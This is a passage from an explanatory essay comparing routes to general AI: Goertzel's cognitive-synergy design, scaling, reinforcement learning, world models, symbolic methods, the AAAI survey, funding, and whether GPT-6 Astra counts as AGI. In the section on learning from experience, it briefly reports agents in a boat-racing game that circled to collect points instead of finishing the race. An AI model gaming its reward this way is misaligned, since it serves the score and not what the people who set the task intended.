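None of the game comparisons and planning tests in the earlier sections included OpenCog or Hyperon, so those results can't be used to compare either system with MuZero, LAMA or GPT-5. CogPrime was also unfinished when Goertzel made his main arguments, so the complete design couldn't be tested. In 2012, he said developers had implemented only part of it. In 2017, some of its processes were in the graph and others in separate programs, and the common method he had proposed didn't yet control them. In 2023, Hyperon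 was still in development.

In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel calls his arguments about synergy in the design "hand-wavy" and notes that nobody had systematically studied the synergy between two of the design's methods for forming concepts. The paper defines how to measure synergy but reports no measurements.

An informative experiment would run the same components on tasks they had not seen, in three ways: separately, side by side with only final answers exchanged, and with full access to one another's partial results. Each version would get the same total computing time. If the third version solved many problems that the other two couldn't, it would support Goertzel's central claim even if its overall score were far below that of a leading language model. A high score from the whole system without this comparison would be less informative, because one strong component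 might have solved most of the problems by itself.

### Do the weaknesses add up?

A combination of weak algorithms can perform worse than the best of them alone. If the perception network mistakes a ball for a block, PLN may reason correctly from that false fact, and MOSES may evolve a program based on it. Each translation between components also takes extra computation and can introduce another error.

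Goertzel replies that a chain of separate modules is the wrong design. CogPrime is supposed to do better than the same components in "black boxes" because each component can use the others to correct or redirect its work. Truth values also carry uncertainty from one component to the next, so PLN can treat a blurred image as weak evidence rather than as fact.

This answers the objection in principle, but it depends on components being able to detect their own errors. A process with high confidence in a wrong estimate isn't stuck by Goertzel's definition, so it continues without requesting help. The overrated moves that misdirected MuZero's search in Sokoban were probably errors of this kind.

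The reply can also make the theory impossible to disprove, because if an integrated system performs poorly, supporters can always say that its designers integrated it in the wrong way. To make the claim testable, supporters would have to specify in advance which components should help each other, on which problems and by how much. The 2017 measure provides a way to do so.

### Could one network learn the integration?

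Large networks may learn to combine different abilities without a designer dividing them into modules. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to check its own work, SR²AM plans and acts with a single language model, and the Sokoban network learned to plan without a built-in planner. Sutton argues in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that exploit growing computing power tend to beat hand-designed knowledge, which also counts against a design with this many specified parts.

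Goertzel conceded in 2012 that a single memory and processing system could in principle handle every kind of pattern, but argued that specialisation was necessary to make general intelligence efficient enough for the computers available. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a survey that covers his design, similarly warns that storing everything in one system is likely to cause a combinatorial explosion as inputs grow.

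Language models have weakened this argument. One network now handles facts, programs, plans and conversation, and computers are far more powerful than they were in 2012. The remaining claim is that a network which learns everything in one form will need much more data and computation than a system with suitable parts. The Fast Company article says that larger models are still improving but that each gain is becoming more expensive. Without results from a working alternative, though, nobody can say whether Hyperon would need less data and computation.

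In 2023, Goertzel and his colleagues also doubted that a system centred on a language model could reach human-level AGI, because they thought its structure was too simple for the many connected abilities this requires. Continual learning is now his most specific example. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agrees that continual learning is a major bottleneck, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said there is evidence that it is "not as difficult as it seems".

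A compromise is to leave most of the work to one network and add only the parts it lacks. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning, so even a very capable network can benefit from better software around it. But that software needed no probabilistic logic, evolutionary learning or shared graph. To make his case, Goertzel would need to identify tasks on which these additions help a strong network more than extra training or a simple memory would.

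## Why do researchers disagree about the need for new algorithms?

Most leading AI researchers expect that making models bigger and training them on more data with more computation will keep improving them for now. They disagree about whether this will lead to general intelligence and, if it won't, about what is missing. Goertzel thinks the missing piece is better integration. Transformer's 2026 article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several other answers but finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

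### Scaling current methods

The most optimistic statements come from companies that build the largest models. Fortune (2025) reported in March 2025 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said artificial general intelligence (AGI) "could come as early as 2026". On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believes his company has reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Such early dates leave little time to invent and test a fundamentally different approach, though neither statement is about algorithms. Brockman was presenting GPT-6 Astra, the product of OpenAI's largest training run, which used more than 100,000 graphics processors. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and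 alignment (training a model to behave as people intend).

The best argument for scaling is that it has worked predictably. As developers put more computation into pretraining, a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve called a power law. If the error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, then ten times the computation cuts the error by about 11%, whether the model is small or large. A company can therefore estimate how much the error will fall before it spends the money. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies love scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest. Paying researchers to look for new ideas is much riskier.

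Sceptics can cite the same curve, because with this exponent, halving the error takes about a million (2^20) times as much computation. The curve also describes only how well the model predicts text, so nobody can use it to work out which tasks a larger model will be able to do.

### One or two missing ideas

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. In a 2026 podcast interview that Transformer quotes, he said that existing techniques might scale up to general intelligence "with some innovation". He saw a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing.

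Sutskever has shifted his emphasis from scaling to research. In 2012 he helped build AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success persuaded many researchers to build larger networks, and he later helped lead OpenAI as it scaled up language models. In the interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an "age of research" and 2020 to 2025 an "age of scaling", and said the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He expects more computation to keep helping, but doubts that 100 times as much would transform everything.

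Sutskever's main reason is that models generalise far worse than people. One possible explanation is that evolution gave people useful knowledge in advance. He finds this plausible for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, and people still learn them well. He concludes that people probably have a better way of learning. He allows that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, in which case machines might need much more computing power to match them.

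Sutskever says he has opinions about the missing principle but can't discuss them openly, so outsiders can't judge what his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), is working on.

### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton and David Silver want AI systems to learn mainly from the results of their own actions instead of from human examples. Sutton thinks this requires new learning methods, and in May 2026 he still called continual learning an unsolved problem. Silver, his former student, led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning from 2013 to 2026. When he raised money for his own company, Ineffable Intelligence, in April 2026, he said he wanted a place where "the full ambition of the reinforcement learning paradigm can flourish".

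Their best evidence is AlphaGo Zero, which beat a similar network trained on human games. A program that imitates people has no examples of play better than the best human's, while one that learns from wins and losses can discover better play. Biology also gives some support to temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Barto described in the 1980s. Neuroscientists later found that the brain's dopamine system seems to work in much the same way.

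The approach is harder to apply outside games. Even AlphaGo Zero's first random games had a winner, so it could learn from each one, whereas DeepSeek's reasoning training had to start from a network that had already learned from human writing. The reward also has to match what people want. OpenAI's researchers trained agents to race boats in a video game that gave points for hitting targets along the course, but the agents drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

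Silver claims that learning from experience can go further than language models. He also wrote that language models would succeed without him and were "in good hands".

### World models and built-in planning

Yann LeCun said before he left Meta in 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). His new company, AMI Labs, is working on world models, which predict the results of actions. LeCun argues that an agent with a good model of cause and effect can test its ideas before acting, and that predicting words or pixels is a poor way to get such a model. According to Transformer, supporters of world models suspect that language models fail at long tasks because they lack a good model of cause and effect.

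Supporters of scaling can reply that a language model may form a world model without anyone designing one. The theorem by Richens and colleagues partly supports this, because it shows that any sufficiently general agent must have learned a predictive model, whatever its design. But it doesn't show that training on text produces such an agent. The Othello and Manhattan experiments are also inconclusive, because the Othello network learned a usable representation of the board but the Manhattan network learned an impossible map.

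World models also need to be scaled up. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, calls today's general-purpose world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", referring to OpenAI's 2019 language model. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and its successor had 175 billion. A similar increase in scale for world models would take much more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks, which is far scarcer than text. Some companies already pay people to wear head cameras while they cook and do laundry.

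### Symbols and program search

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has campaigned for years for systems that represent the world in explicit symbols. In December 2025 he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for general intelligence and said they lack world models, as Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reported. Symbols have the advantage that a rule applies in every case. If a program stores the facts that a cup is in a box and the box is in a car, it can use one rule about containers to conclude that the cup moves when the car does, however unusual the cup, box or car.

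François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, wants AI to search for programs. Suppose a puzzle gives the examples 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7. A search through short programs will find "double the number and add one", which gives 2,001 for an input of 1,000, far larger than any of the examples. Three examples don't prove the rule, because "list the odd primes" also fits them but gives 11 for the next input instead of 9. Preferring shorter programs settles most such ties. But the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so Chollet wants a neural network to suggest where to search, much as AlphaZero's network suggests moves. In January 2025 he co-founded a laboratory, Ndea, to develop this combination.

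Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who runs Unreasonable Labs, thinks a language model can recombine what it has stored but can't add truly new concepts, because its structure and weights are fixed after training. He compares the model to a very dense net that always has some small holes, however much data goes into it. His company combines language models with a symbolic procedure to suggest scientific ideas.

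It is hard to test whether a system's results depend on its symbolic part. Unreasonable Labs reported that its system had designed a strong, flexible and lightweight sheet with a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. When a reporter and an editor at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, it produced a similar design. Scientists have published work on such structures for decades, so both systems may have relied on existing ideas.

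### The Bitter Lesson

People on both sides of the argument about scaling cite *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton's March 2019 essay. He describes a pattern he sees throughout 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from a more general method that can use growing amounts of computation. One of his examples is the chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching on a massive scale. Sutton recommends two general methods, search and learning.

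Econlib, an economics website, says the essay is commonly read as an argument for larger models with more data and computation. Language models fit this reading well because they did better than many systems that had a theory of grammar, physics or other people's minds, even though their designers gave them no such theory.

But Sutton also argues, as the second lesson of his essay, that the contents of minds are too complex for people to build in, so researchers should build methods that can discover this complexity. He wants agents that "discover like we can" rather than contain what people have already discovered. A language model pretrained on human writing contains much of what people have discovered. Sutskever told Patel that the supply of such data is "very clearly finite", which would also limit how much computation pretraining can use.

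Sutton's essay argues most directly against hand-built structure, such as Marcus's symbols, LeCun's six modules and Goertzel's many components. But the line between hand-built and learned systems isn't sharp. AlphaZero's designers built in the rules of each game and a tree search, and the Sokoban network owed part of its success to a built-in layout that matched the board. Sutton expects built-in knowledge to help in the short term, but the essay gives no way to tell how long the short term will last.

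The essay also doesn't claim that the right general methods already exist. Temporal-difference learning was once a new algorithm that other researchers could later scale up. Someone can therefore accept the lesson completely and still think, as Sutton does, that AI needs new learning algorithms.

### The AAAI survey

The most widely quoted evidence of researchers' opinions is a community survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), published in its March 2025 study of the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 respondents. In the study's chapter on general intelligence, 76% of respondents rated it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

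This wording covers more than language models, since "current AI approaches" in 2025 could also include reinforcement learning, world models, and combinations of networks with search. Press reports often described the question more narrowly. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, mentions only language models, and TechSpot said the question was about adding computing power and data to current models. The wording also doesn't specify how much innovation would still count as scaling up, so Hassabis's view could fit more than one answer.

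RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) also reports that 84% of respondents thought neural networks alone were insufficient. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program, so someone could agree and still think existing algorithms are enough.

About 67% of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% of all respondents were students, and just over half were from North America. People at the largest laboratories know more about unreleased models, but they also have a financial reason to be optimistic. Academics have less access to the largest models, and many have spent their careers on the alternatives.

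Respondents could also choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other AI with bodies. If between 31% and 55% answered the questions about general intelligence, the 76% is out of about 150 to 260 people. Self-selection probably affected the results on reasoning as well. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, but 79% of this group had said that reasoning was relevant to their own research.

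The team worked on the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were just appearing. No one seems to have repeated the survey since. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presented a video discussion of general intelligence by members of the team in December 2025. The Computing Community Consortium's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025) draws on roundtables with AAAI fellows and other researchers, but says that the ideas are its writers' own. Neither publication therefore shows whether opinion in the field has changed.

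### Money behind the alternatives

Several of the researchers who doubt that scaling is enough have raised large sums. Transformer reports the funding in this table, except for the figure for SSI, which Sutskever gave to Patel:

| Company | Main approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| SSI (Sutskever) | Undisclosed | $3 billion |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models | Over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | Reinforcement learning | Over $1 billion |
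| World Labs (Fei-Fei Li) | World models | $1 billion |
| Odyssey (Cameron) | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs (Cao) | Language models with symbolic methods | $13.5 million |

The total is a little over $6 billion. Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that researchers don't need the largest computers to show that a new idea works. AlexNet ran on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64.

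These sums show that the founders and their investors are serious, but they aren't evidence that the ideas work. AMI Labs raised its money with no plans to generate revenue, and Ineffable Intelligence has no product. Investors may also be following a fashion. Alexandre LeBrun, AMI Labs' chief executive, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

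Two large laboratories, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, are also funding alternatives while they continue scaling. Google DeepMind is building world models, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new designs for AI models.

### What the disagreement is about

Part of the disagreement is about words. Developers have moved from scaling up pretraining to scaling up reinforcement learning, which changed how models are trained but relied on an old learning principle. One person can call this the continued success of scaling, and another can call it proof that pretraining wasn't enough. Sutskever finds it "a little bit ambiguous" whether a better way to use the same computers counts as scaling. Hassabis's phrase "with some innovation" is just as open to interpretation, so he may be closer to Amodei than he sounds. Sutton wants agents that learn continually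 and create their own features, which would be a larger change under any definition.

Researchers also disagree about what success on a test proves. In 2022, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander pointed out that most of the flaws on Marcus's lists had quickly disappeared in later versions of GPT. Marcus replied that the models had been trained on more data about how people use words, but still had no model of the world. Alexander was judging the models by their answers, and Marcus by how they produced them. Correct answers can't fully refute Marcus's claim, because he can always attribute them to data. His claim would be easier to test if he named tasks that no system without a world model could do.

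Marcus has since claimed support from GPT-6 Astra. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, Physics Forums user gleem quotes his early reaction that the model seemed "a genuine advance". Marcus added that Astra builds and manipulates symbolic world models in some of its most impressive work, which he called "extraordinarily vindicating". If he is right about Astra, this supports his view that symbols are useful. But if a trained network learned to write these models when it needed them, that weakens the case that designers have to build the symbolic part themselves.

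Some researchers care more about how much experience a system needs than about what it can eventually do. The Transformer article cites its author's 50 supervised hours of learning to drive, or 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, about 130,000 times as far, and billions more in simulation. A passenger cares mainly about whether the car drives safely, and every Waymo car can use what the others have learned. But needing that much experience would be a serious failure in a robot that has to learn a new job in someone's home.

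The comparison leaves out what the teenager already knew. Sutskever recalls that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive. Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Convergent Research, adds that people may have an advantage only in learning what matters in the human world, and none in predicting how a protein folds.

Sutskever also thinks a value function would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that developers can get everything it offers without one, "just more slowly". On this view, a missing algorithm might affect only the resources needed to reach general intelligence. If developers needed a million times more resources without it, however, they could not proceed, and the distinction between inefficient and impossible would have little practical importance.

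Researchers also disagree because they have different kinds of tasks in mind. Programs can check answers in mathematics and coding, and progress there has been fast. But people also learn where there is no clear right answer. Patel's example is young researchers who learn by watching how a mentor thinks, without a score for each attempt. Someone who thinks most valuable work can be turned into checkable tasks has good reason to expect current methods to be enough, while someone who thinks the hardest part is deciding what to attempt will see the same progress as much less important.

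The last disagreement is about how soon AI systems will be able to do AI research. If they can, scaled-up language models might discover the missing algorithms themselves, which could make the other disagreements irrelevant. Marblestone says that scaling might not solve continual learning automatically, but that a model "might invent a way to solve continual learning, because it's a researcher". He doubts this will happen soon, because he thinks language models will struggle to go beyond the current paradigm. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two.

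New learning algorithms are unusually well suited to such a search, because a program can train a small network with each candidate and measure the result. But success in small tests doesn't guarantee success at a larger scale. As Patel pointed out, the transformer won acceptance only as researchers confirmed its value with more and more computation. OpenAI says Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. This is a step towards automation, but it doesn't show that models can invent a new way to train.

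### Predictions and outcomes

Dated predictions offer some check on both sides, though few of them are precise enough to fail. This is how they stand in early October 2026:

| Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|
| Amodei, reported in March 2025: AGI "could come as early as 2026" | Brockman says it has arrived, and others disagree |
| Marcus, autumn 2025: AGI "is not imminent" | Disputed for the same reason |
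| Andrej Karpathy, autumn 2025: AGI is about a decade away | Too early to judge |
| Sutskever, November 2025: 100 times the scale would not transform everything | No clean test, because training methods have changed as well |
| Chollet, February 2026: models would master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year | GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score after seven months, but only with one of two harnesses |

Amodei said only that AGI "could" arrive in 2026, so he wouldn't strictly be wrong if it didn't. Another of Marcus's claims is easier to check against later events. In his 2025 New York Times essay *How to Rethink A.I.*, he wrote that adding data helps language models only to a degree and that the gains from scaling had started to run out. The large gains of the following year, including Astra's, make the claim about scaling look premature, but they don't refute the one about data, because developers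 had also greatly expanded reinforcement learning.

Chollet's forecast was the most specific, and if anything too cautious. He expected scores to rise quickly once the large laboratories targeted the test, so this doesn't count against his wider view. Since 2019 he has defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he can treat a high score after heavy preparation as weak evidence of intelligence. ARC-AGI-3's scoring reflects the same definition.

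Researchers on both sides could cite the history of the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. The New York Times reported that it was the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk, see and write. By 1971, researchers who wrote rules by hand dominated the field, and the perceptron looked like a failure. The prediction was wrong about the date but partly right about the method, since today's language models descend from the perceptron. However, these models also needed better training methods and vastly more computation.

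### Is GPT-6 Astra general intelligence?

Brockman's claims about Astra varied in strength. He told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. He also said that in a few years people might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition of AGI.

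The best evidence for him is the range of Astra's work. OpenAI says that Astra can lay out a circuit board, build a city in a 3D program and draft a tax return. It also helped improve a mathematical result about the gaps between prime numbers. Most of these examples come from OpenAI, and Axios cautioned that it is not yet clear how well Astra does such work in the real world without critical errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* points out that OpenAI did not administer ARC-AGI-3, a test in which Astra matched people on games it hadn't seen. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic's rival model, Claude Fable 5, had no published score on the test, so the result couldn't show how far ahead Astra was.

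Information Age reported that AI experts questioned Brockman's claim. Marcus wanted to see more evidence, and by 7 September he was disputing that Astra is AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. The ARC Prize Foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

Much of the dispute depends on how AGI is defined. Information Age gives the usual definition as an AI system equal to humans in intelligence, which doesn't specify which tasks or which people to compare. Sutskever told Patel that the term arose in reaction to "narrow" programs that could only play chess, so it came to mean a system that can do everything. He said a human being is not an AGI by that standard, because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead.

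Astra probably has a wider range of skills than any one person, but it is less clear whether it can learn a new job over several months as a person does. A language model whose weights are fixed after training has to keep anything it learns on the job in notes or other text. That kind of memory seems to have helped Astra in the short games of ARC-AGI-3, but a job lasts much longer. A fairer test of Sutskever's standard would give Astra and a new employee the same unfamiliar job and measure how quickly each improved.

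Researchers could agree that Astra is generally intelligent and still disagree about whether it needed new algorithms. OpenAI credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment in its announcement, but these categories are so broad that the training could have used only known methods on a larger scale or included a new learning rule that outsiders would count as one of Hassabis's missing ideas.
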